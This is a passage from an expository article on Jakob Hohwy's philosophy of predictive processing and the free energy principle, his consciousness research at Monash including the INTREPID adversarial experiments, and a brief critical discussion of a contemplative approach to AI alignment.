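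According to Hohwy, Otto only has beliefs about the notebook. He expects it to be precise, so he trusts it, and on the way to the museum he predicts sensory input that includes the sight of its pages. Inga's memory shapes what she expects to see, but she does not predict any input from the memory itself. This is probably Hohwy's best argument against Clark, because the difference between Otto and Inga comes from the theory itself and not from a prejudice that the mind must be inside the skull.

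Hohwy added that the notebook does not exchange predictions and errors with the brain. In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, Clark (2017) answered by imagining an alien whose brain stores exact images that stay inert until the alien retrieves and interprets them. Most people would count the store as part of the alien's memory, so it seems that part of a mind need not make predictions. Hohwy could reply that the store is outside the alien's mind because the alien interprets the images much as it interprets sensory input. But then something that is inside the alien's head and works as its memory would not be part of its mind.

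Hohwy also thought that a person with a notebook might minimise prediction error for a while, but that the biological organism probably does it best in the long run. Clark compared the notebook to a spider's web, which is outside the spider's body but belongs to the system that keeps it alive. Finally, Hohwy objected that the notebook would be both part of Otto's mind and an object that his mind represents, which seems to require two overlapping agents. Clark pointed to a blind person's cane, which helps her gather evidence while she uses it and becomes an object to find when she loses it.

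Both philosophers expressed the dispute in terms of Markov blankets, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988. In a network of variables, a variable's Markov blanket consists of the variables that directly influence it, the variables it directly influences, and any others that directly influence those. Anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the variable from the rest of the network. In a simple thermostat, for example, a circuit receives a reading from a sensor and controls a switch. Someone who knows the reading and the position of the switch learns nothing more about the circuit from the temperature of the room. In Hohwy's version, the brain's internal states are like the circuit, and its sensory and active states form the blanket.

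Clark mainly argued that there are many such blankets and that they change. Cells, organs and whole animals each have one, and an animal that goes through metamorphosis replaces its old boundaries with new ones. He concluded that the choice of boundary depends on what one wants to explain. Hohwy had noticed a similar problem in 2014. Without the lowest level of the brain's hierarchy, the remaining levels would still form a self-evidencing system, with a smaller boundary. He suggested giving priority to the system that minimises prediction error best in the long run, and thought this would most plausibly be the nervous system of an ordinary organism. But he did not calculate this for any real case, and it is not obvious that a short-sighted person alone does better in the long run than the same person together with her glasses.

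*Extended predictive minds* argues that Markov blankets do not help to decide whether the mind extends into the environment. This seems right, because Hohwy and Clark disagree about whether a source of evidence can also be part of the mind, and each draws the blanket after answering that question. In *Of Bayes and Bullets*, Anderson argues that Hohwy's conclusion follows from his model of perception, not from predictive processing itself.

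Clark and Hohwy's disagreement about how much detail the brain represents is easier to resolve. Clark pointed out that a baseball fielder can catch a high ball by running so that it appears to move in a straight line, without working out where it will land. He took this to show that people often rely on the world instead of a rich inner model. Hohwy replied that the fielder is predicting a straight line and correcting the errors, and that the fielder's brain must already have modelled a great deal to know that this one cue is enough. Experiments could help, for instance by showing what a fielder still knows about the ball when it disappears in mid-flight.

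Clark has since based his case on planning. In *Extending the Predictive Mind* (2022), he argued that brains select actions by predicting what those actions would lead to, and that this may explain how processes spanning brain, body and world arise. Hohwy can accept this as a description of what Otto does and still deny that the notebook is part of Otto's mind.

### From a hypothesis to a principle

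In *The Neural Organ Explains the Mind* (2015), Hohwy compared the free energy principle with the theory of evolution and held that the principle's success depended on empirical evidence. In *Self-supervision, normativity and the free energy principle* (2020), he defended it on quite different grounds, as an analysis of what it means for a self-organising system to exist.

The analysis starts from the fact that such a system stays within a limited range of states, as a human body stays close to 37 degrees. Some states are therefore probable for the system and others surprising. To persist, it has to avoid the surprising ones, which it can do by reducing free energy. On this view, an experiment cannot confirm the principle, just as it cannot confirm a definition. Hohwy compared the principle to Hamilton's principle, which physicists use to derive the motion of a mechanical system once they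 know the forces on it.

Experiments can test what Hohwy calls process theories, which describe how particular systems reduce free energy. Predictive coding is one such theory, so the Monash recordings of brain responses to faces and houses could count against it, but not against the free energy principle.

The 2020 article also gives a reason to want such a principle. Engineers often train a machine-learning system on labelled examples, such as pictures marked "dog" or "sheep", but nobody labels a brain's input. The brain has to be self-supervised, correcting itself using only its input and its own model. This raises the old philosophical problem of why taking a distant sheep for a dog is a mistake, and not the correct use of a concept that covers both dogs and distant sheep. Kripke's question about "plus" and "quus" has the same form. Hohwy answers that a belief is wrong to the extent that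 it departs from what Bayes' rule would give, and that a system moves towards the right belief by reducing free energy. In the footprint example, the undecided belief is wrong by 0.223, whether or not the woman ever learns who came by.

This provides a standard of error without a teacher, but the standard depends on the model. If postmen actually leave more prints than burglars, the woman can reach zero divergence and still be wrong about who was outside. Over time, poor predictions should lead her to a better model, so Hohwy's answer works best for beliefs that are repeatedly tested against new evidence.

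### What the 2026 book changes

MIT Press published Hohwy's *The Self-Evidencing Agent* in February 2026. In its introduction, Hohwy distinguishes two roads to predictive processing. On the "low road", researchers explain one phenomenon after another and gain confidence as the successes add up. Hohwy takes the "high road", which starts from existence and proceeds by conceptual analysis and mathematics. He thinks the evidence for the process theories is promising but that "the empirical jury is still out", and that his case is only as strong as each step of the a priori argument.

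He also reverses the order of explanation in *The Predictive Mind*, starting from precision control instead of perception. An agent estimates how uncertain its future input will be, and attention, action and perception follow from this estimate. The walker in the fog, for instance, expects her eyes to be unreliable before she looks for the next lamp post, so she slows down. The change may partly answer the objection about voluntary attention, since plans now influence precision from the start.

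The book extends inference to the best explanation to decisions. In the classical theory, a rational agent compares the expected value of every option, which no real person can do. Psychologists often propose that people use simple rules of thumb instead. Hohwy proposes "inference to the best decision", in which people use their model to try out possible plans and keep improving on the best one so far. He compares this to climbing a hill, where a climber who can see only the ground nearby may end up on a lower peak than someone who started elsewhere. Similarly, two people with different models can both reason well and decide differently.

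Agents judge plans by risk and ambiguity. Risk is how much the outcomes they expect differ from those they prefer, and ambiguity is how unclear their observations would be along the way. Someone choosing between two routes to a museum might take the longer one because it is well signposted. Hohwy treats reducing uncertainty as the basic aim of action and derives the pursuit of both utility and knowledge from it. To do so, he has to describe wanting to be at the museum as expecting to be there. This unifies the theory but makes it hard to think of a desire that could count against it.

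The "self" in "self-evidencing" is the model that gains the evidence. Hohwy identifies a person's self with the part of this model that represents causes originating within her. She can change who she is by acting to get evidence about herself. For example, she might join a choir to find out whether she is sociable, and become more so. Hohwy denies that values and ethics follow from self-evidencing alone, and gives democratic discussion a role in working them out. The agent he describes is causally part of the world but has only its own evidence to go on, so the boundary from the 2014 article remains.

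### Circles, blankets and living things

If agents look for evidence that suits their own model, it is unclear why the model should be true. Hohwy answers that self-evidencing is partly self-serving but still leads to accurate beliefs, and that it places agents between always being wrong and never being wrong. The formula partly supports him, since an agent cannot remove the surprise of an observation by reinterpreting it. But she can avoid the observation, as a woman who fears burglars could do by keeping her curtains closed. Critics have pressed an extreme version, the dark-room problem, in which an agent that wants to avoid surprise should find a dark room and stay there. On Hohwy's 2014 account of action, agents would not stay, because they expect any unchanging input to become less reliable and therefore keep moving. A hungry agent would also soon find the dark room surprising. These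 replies work where avoidance eventually causes problems, but an agent could hold a false belief for life if it never caused any.

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2022) object to using blankets to settle questions such as where the mind ends. Pearl's blankets are features of a statistical model that help a researcher see which variables she can ignore. If she adds a variable, the blanket may move although nothing in the world has changed. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that advocates of the free energy principle often treat blankets as real boundaries in nature, and that the mathematics does not justify this.

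Hohwy mentions the article among criticisms that he thinks published replies have answered, and he says in the book that he is "not swayed". But his own account of the principle concedes part of Bruineberg and colleagues' point. He now calls it a method, and whether it applies to a system depends on how one describes the system. If that is right, a Markov blanket cannot show by itself that the mind ends at the spinal cord. The 2014 argument is less exposed to this objection because its boundary depends on what counts as evidence for the brain, and Hohwy could defend it without mentioning Markov blankets.

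Hohwy refers readers to the philosopher Daniel Williams for critical discussion of the principle's status. Williams argued in 2022 that its defenders conflate two claims. The first is that any system that persists can be described as minimising free energy. This may well be true, but neuroscientists can learn nothing from it about how brains work. The second is that organisms persist because they minimise free energy. This would be informative, but minimising free energy in this sense is not a condition of existence.

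Hohwy distinguishes principles from process theories to avoid this confusion, and he believes the principle still guides research by ruling out theories that depend on an external teacher. This constrains anyone who shares his interest in self-supervision. But Williams's point still applies to the book's central step. An a priori argument can establish at most that humans can be described as self-evidencing agents. Whether their brains control precision or choose plans as Hohwy describes is an empirical question.

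Kathryn Nave's *A Drive to Survive* (2025) attacks the starting point. The MIT Press Podcast's *Kathryn Nave, "A Drive to Survive"* (2026) places the free energy principle in the tradition of cybernetics, which explains the behaviour of both guided missiles and animals by feedback that keeps a system stable. Nave thinks this misses what is special about living things. A missile exists whether or not it is working, but an organism has to keep rebuilding itself out of new material, and what it needs to survive changes as it does so. If she is right, an organism has no fixed range of states for the analysis to start from.

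In the 2020 article, Hohwy distinguished organisms from simpler systems by their ability to model the free energy they expect from different plans and choose between those plans. A machine whose behaviour a designer has fixed in advance cannot do this. The criterion excludes the missile but does not answer Nave's objection, because a system that chooses between plans still needs preferred states to compare them with. Hohwy could let those states change slowly, as the book's account of people who reshape themselves suggests, but he would then have to explain what makes the later organism the same self-evidencing agent as the earlier one.

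Hohwy recommends Nave's book to his readers as a detailed counterpart to his own, and an online symposium in May 2026 paired the two books. PhilEvents' *ISPSM Double book symposium* presents them as disagreeing about whether the free energy principle can help us understand what sort of beings humans are. It says Hohwy argues that it can, based on internal representations.

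## The consciousness centre, tests of theories and artificial intelligence, 2016 to 2026

In 2016 Hohwy, the philosopher Tim Bayne and the neuroscientist Adrian Owen published "Are there levels of consciousness?", which has more direct clinical importance than Hohwy's work on self-evidencing. It concerns global states of consciousness, such as wakefulness, dreaming, anaesthesia and the minimally conscious state, in which a patient with a brain injury shows slight and inconsistent signs of awareness. Bayne, Hohwy and Owen argued that there is no single scale for ranking these states, although researchers often rank them on one, from coma at the bottom to full wakefulness at the top.

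Part of their case is that being conscious does not seem to come in degrees. A drowsy person notices less than an alert one, but it is just as true that she is having experiences. Global states also differ in several ways that need not go together. A dreamer may have vivid experiences that she cannot use to answer a question, while a patient with much poorer experiences may be able to follow a simple command. Suppose the dream scores 8 for richness and 1 for control of behaviour, and the patient's state scores 3 and 4. Adding the scores puts the dream ahead, 9 to 7. If control counts three times as much, the patient is ahead, 15 to 11, and it is hard to see what could make one weighting correct. In an interview with Matthieu Koroma, *On different ways of being conscious*, Hohwy describes global states as different modes of consciousness, which a model needs several dimensions to capture.

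This argument still allows some rankings. A state that scores lower than another on every dimension, as deep sedation presumably does compared with ordinary wakefulness, ranks lower however the dimensions are weighted. But a single number could mislead doctors about a patient who does well on one dimension and badly on another.

Hohwy's profile at Monash University lists him as an associate editor of the journal *Neuroscience of Consciousness* from 2015 and as a keynote or plenary speaker at the 2016 meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness. That year he also began a project on consciousness and prediction with several partners, including Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex.

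### A centre for consciousness and contemplation

Martin Hosking and his wife Loreto gave $12 million through their Three Springs Foundation to establish the Monash Centre for Consciousness and Contemplative Studies (M3CS). Hosking valued contemplative practices such as meditation and reflection, and during the Covid-19 pandemic he noticed that Australia had no academic centre for studying them, according to Monash University's *Connecting mind, science, and humanity*. Monash formally recognised the centre in May 2021, and it officially launched a year later. Its mission is to make contemplative practices central to the understanding of consciousness and to human flourishing. Hohwy directs the centre and its research, and Craig Hassed, a professor of general practice and an expert on mindfulness, directs its teaching.

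Both of the centre's subjects can be described in terms of active inference. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of meditation that Lars Sandved-Smith, a doctoral student at the centre, built with colleagues. The simulated agent prefers to stay focused but sometimes becomes distracted, which lowers the precision of its sensory input. A higher level of the model tracks whether the agent is focused. When this tracking is imprecise, the agent stays distracted for longer and notices its lapse only when an unexpected tone produces a large prediction error. Whyte and colleagues value the model mainly for clarifying concepts, since it was not built to fit data from meditators.

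The Monash Centre for Consciousness and Contemplative Studies' *2024–2025 Annual Report* counts about 25 active members and 15 postgraduate students. That year the centre had 322 enrolments in its own units, which include one called True Happiness, and taught mindfulness to about 4,250 students within degrees such as medicine and engineering. It also ran a project on how Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people who feel disconnected from their culture can reconnect with it. In its first four years, the centre published 130 articles and chapters. The report's evidence that the teaching helps students comes from surveys and testimonials, which cannot show how the same students would have fared without the teaching.

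The centre's researchers also found that the balance of top-down and bottom-up brain signals differs between experienced meditators and other people, both at rest and during tasks. One would expect such a difference if meditation changes how the brain sets precision. But people whose brains already work this way may be more likely to keep meditating, and a comparison of existing groups cannot rule that out.

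### What Hohwy tries to explain

Hohwy had worked out his approach to consciousness before the centre launched. In 2020 he and Seth returned to the search for neural correlates of consciousness. Researchers study the contents of experience with methods such as binocular rivalry, and global states with sleep and anaesthesia. Hohwy and Seth (2020) note that people with very different theories, even dualists, can accept these methods. But the methods can produce a list of correlates without explaining why those brain processes go with those experiences. Hohwy and Seth proposed using predictive processing to explain this, by matching features of experience to particular kinds of prediction, but they did not treat it as a theory of consciousness in its own right.

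Hohwy's *Conscious self-evidencing* (2022) gives the reason most clearly. If every self-organising system is self-evidencing, then self-evidencing cannot separate conscious systems from unconscious ones. Hohwy rejects the reply that all such systems are at least slightly conscious, because nobody can get from that minimal consciousness to the human kind without adding specific brain processes, which then provide the whole explanation.

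He starts instead from a list of features to explain, such as perception, the unity and flow of experience, the sense of self, and the ability to dream or imagine, and looks for a form of self-evidencing that fits each. He is agnostic about the hard problem, which is why any physical process comes with experience, and accepts that it may remain even after every feature on the list is explained. This approach seems reasonable for medicine, since doctors can learn a lot about delirium without solving the mind-body problem. It helps less with an unfamiliar creature or machine, because people could still wonder whether it feels anything even if it had the functions on the list.

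In chapter 9 of the 2026 book, Hohwy makes the more definite claim that active inference is necessary for changes in conscious content. An agent that chooses between plans has to consider what it would observe under each, including those it never carries out. Hohwy thinks this is why experience is characteristically detached from present input, especially in humans, whose surroundings change abruptly. He says this account does not solve the hard problem.

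### The minimal theory

The 2024 paper by Whyte and colleagues, with Hohwy as last author and Friston and Seth among the others, develops the claim into what it calls a minimal theory of consciousness. The theory has three parts:

1. All behaviour, conscious or not, serves to minimise free energy, both now and in the expected future.
2. The contents of consciousness correspond to beliefs about the hidden causes of sensory input. An experience cannot change unless such a belief changes, though a belief can change without any change in experience.
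3. A belief is conscious if it is able to guide a choice between distinct courses of action. For this it has to be precise enough to tell the alternatives apart, and last long enough to be used.

For example, as the walker in the fog keeps her balance, her brain continually adjusts its estimates of the angle of her ankles. These estimates drive reflexes and stay unconscious. Her belief that a lamp post is about 20 metres ahead lasts long enough for her to decide whether to slow down, so it can be conscious even if she makes no decision.

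Whyte and colleagues support the theory with simulations. In one, a model is tested on two kinds of surprise: an odd tone in a short sequence, and a break in a pattern that extends over many sequences. Awake people show an early brain response to the first and a later one to the second, but the later response disappears in sleep. The model showed the same change when the researchers lowered the precision of its expectations about how the slower patterns unfold. They acknowledge that this explains a missing brain signal but does not by itself explain why sleepers lose consciousness.

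Another simulation returns to binocular rivalry. In Hohwy's 2008 account, perception switches because the signal from the suppressed picture remains unexplained. In a model that he published with Thomas Parr, Corcoran and Friston in 2019, the brain switches its attention in order to learn more. Whyte and colleagues reused this model. It gets useful observations only from the eye it attends to, and these are right 70% of the time. Meanwhile it becomes less certain about the other eye's picture. What it can expect to learn from an observation is:

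expected gain = average surprise of the observation − average surprise if the cause were already known

Suppose the model's confidence is 90% for the picture it has been attending to and 50% for the other. The expected gain is 0.641 − 0.611 = 0.030 from another look at the first picture and 0.693 − 0.611 = 0.082 from a look at the second, so attention switches.

This model can also include reward, which critics had said was missing from the 2008 account. When Whyte and colleagues made one picture rewarding, the model attended to it for longer, and reducing that picture's contrast cancelled the bias. They offer this as a prediction for experiments on people. The model improves on the 2008 account because the trade-off between reward and information follows from how active inference scores plans.

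*Active Inference as a Computational Framework for Consciousness*, by Vilas, Auksztulewicz and Melloni (2021), had already argued that proposals of this kind needed refinement, for instance through computational models, to become a theory of the processes behind consciousness. The simulations partly provide this refinement, but they also make it more obvious that defenders can replace a failed model without giving up the theory. Whyte and colleagues raise this problem themselves and answer that their models share a small set of quantities, so some failures would count against many of them. For example, nearly all of the models explain attention by precision, so an effect of attention that precision could not explain would damage most of them. This limits the theory's flexibility, but researchers still have to decide which failures are serious.

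The third part of the theory is also open to an objection from Ned Block, whose "harder problem" Hohwy had addressed in 2004. Block distinguishes having an experience from having access to it for reasoning and report. If a belief can guide a person's choice, the person can access it. Anyone who agrees with Block that people may experience more than they can access will therefore think the theory has explained access rather than experience.

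### A test designed with rivals

The INTREPID project is testing the claim about active inference. It is an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree on experiments and record their predictions in advance. Friston leads the side supporting active inference. Giulio Tononi leads the side supporting integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with how the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. Cyriel Pennartz leads the side supporting neurorepresentationalism, another predictive theory, which holds that experience is a rich representation of the body and its surroundings and can change without any choice of action. The collaboration also covers questions far from Hohwy's, such as whether inactive neurons could contribute to consciousness, according to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Integrated Information Theory & Predictive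 Processing Accounts of Consciousness* (2025).

*The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for the Monash experiments. Hohwy and all three theory leads are co-authors. A second laboratory, in Jena, Germany, runs the same experiments. They use motion-induced blindness, in which a rotating pattern makes a stationary object at the edge of vision seem to vanish. Each participant looks at a central dot and presses a button when a face to one side disappears. Shortly afterwards, the dot changes colour. In the active condition, the participant then looks at where the face was. In the passive condition, the participant keeps looking at the dot while the whole display moves, replaying an eye movement recorded earlier, until the face reaches the centre of vision. The eyes therefore receive matching input in both conditions,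 but the participant moves them to get it only in the active condition.

In Experiment A, participants report when they see the face again. In Experiment B, the computer removes the face as soon as the participant's gaze comes within a certain distance of it. The computer adjusts this distance after each trial to find the one at which the participant sees the face reappear half the time. If looking helps people to see, this distance should be larger in the active condition, because they should be able to see the face even when it is removed earlier. The plan is to test until 55 participants have provided usable data.

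| Theory | Time until the face reappears when people look actively | Removal distance when people look actively | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active inference | Shorter | Larger | High |
| Neurorepresentationalism | Shorter or the same | Larger or the same | Medium |
| Integrated information theory | Shorter or the same | Larger or the same | Low |

The experiments can lower confidence in active inference more than they can raise it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that active inference gives a probability of 0.9 to a shorter time and 0.1 to no difference, while a rival gives 0.5 to each. Someone who considers the two theories equally likely should raise her confidence in active inference from 50% to 64% if the time is shorter, since 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64, and lower it to 17% if there is no difference, since 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17. Hohwy and his colleagues deserve some credit for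 accepting a test on these terms.

But the experiments test only a weaker consequence of the claim, that experience changes more slowly when there is less active inference. People in the passive condition can still direct their attention to the face, and attention is a kind of action under active inference. Robinson and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to remove all active inference without making the participant unconscious. Arousal is a further complication, since moving the eyes may simply make people more alert. The researchers measure heartbeat and pupil size to adjust for this, but arousal is part of the process under test according to active inference and a separate influence according to the other two theories.

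The teams were collecting data when the protocol appeared in December 2025, and they do not seem to have published results by December 2026. In Nautilus' *Inside the big bet on consciousness*, a researcher with a small part in INTREPID writes that a theory's main proponents are very unlikely to change their minds whatever the results, but that the work is useful because other researchers might.

### Conscious machines and wise machines

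Hohwy's remarks about artificial intelligence (AI) are mostly questions. In 2021 he told Monash Lens' *Mind matters* that people can imagine a computer wired up just like a brain, and "can also easily imagine that computer is not conscious". He was illustrating how hard it is to explain experience in terms of firing neurons. The remark does not commit him to the view that such a computer would not be conscious, and what people can imagine is weak evidence either way. In his 2004 reply to Block, he had argued that a good enough explanation could lead researchers to discover that an android is conscious.

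He has not claimed to have that explanation. He holds that self-evidencing is not sufficient for consciousness, so on his view a machine would not become conscious just by minimising free energy. In the minimal theory, Whyte and colleagues treat their criterion for a conscious belief as necessary and sufficient in humans and in animals with similar brains, but they are agnostic about whether it is both in vastly different systems. Showing that a program met the criterion would therefore not settle whether it was conscious.

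In his introduction to the centre's 2024–2025 annual report, Hohwy asks whether AI is conscious, self-aware or autonomous, and makes such questions part of the centre's next phase. He has also told Monash University that researchers there are asking whether AI could suffer and how interacting with it changes people's consciousness. He does not say in these statements whether any current AI system is conscious.

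In 2018 Hohwy and six others signed "Conscious machines: Defining questions", a letter in *Science* responding to a review of whether machines could be conscious. The other signatories included Block and Christof Koch, a prominent supporter of integrated information theory, so the letter does not necessarily state Hohwy's own theory. His more practical work includes a 2024 pilot trial of a chatbot designed to change people's behaviour.

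"Contemplative Superalignment", which Ruben Laukkonen, Hohwy and six others presented at a conference on artificial general intelligence in August 2025, proposes making AI safe by building in four principles from contemplative traditions. Superalignment means getting AI systems more capable than humans to act on values that people would endorse. Mindfulness would have the system monitor its own goals, and emptiness would have it avoid treating them as fixed. Non-duality would weaken the system's division between itself and others, and boundless care would give it a concern for all suffering. The proposal fits Hohwy's view that self-evidencing alone does not produce values such as care.

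To test the idea, Laukkonen and colleagues asked existing language models to reflect on the principles before responding. The models then did better on a safety benchmark and cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The annual report describes the aim as AI with care in its computational "DNA". The test falls well short of this, because prompting a model doesn't change its training. A model that behaves more kindly when asked to think about kindness may only be following instructions, and a later instruction could undo the effect. More cooperation is also not always safer, since an agent that cooperates with everyone is easy to exploit. A stronger test would be to train the principles into a model and check whether it still follows them when given a reason to abandon them.

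### The centre after its fifth year

Hohwy was still Professor of Philosophy and director of M3CS in early 2026, according to *Lecturer*, a Monash University advertisement for a post at the centre. In 2024 he won two Monash awards for supervising graduate students, though according to his university profile he is not currently accepting new ones.

In its next phase, the centre plans to study who and what is conscious, and how people can cope in a volatile world. It also wants to make its courses a more permanent part of the university's teaching. Hosking has invited other donors to help pay for teaching, doctoral scholarships and research, but neither he nor the centre has named a new grant to follow the original $12 million. The lectureship Monash advertised was for two years, and its duties included helping the centre apply for grants.
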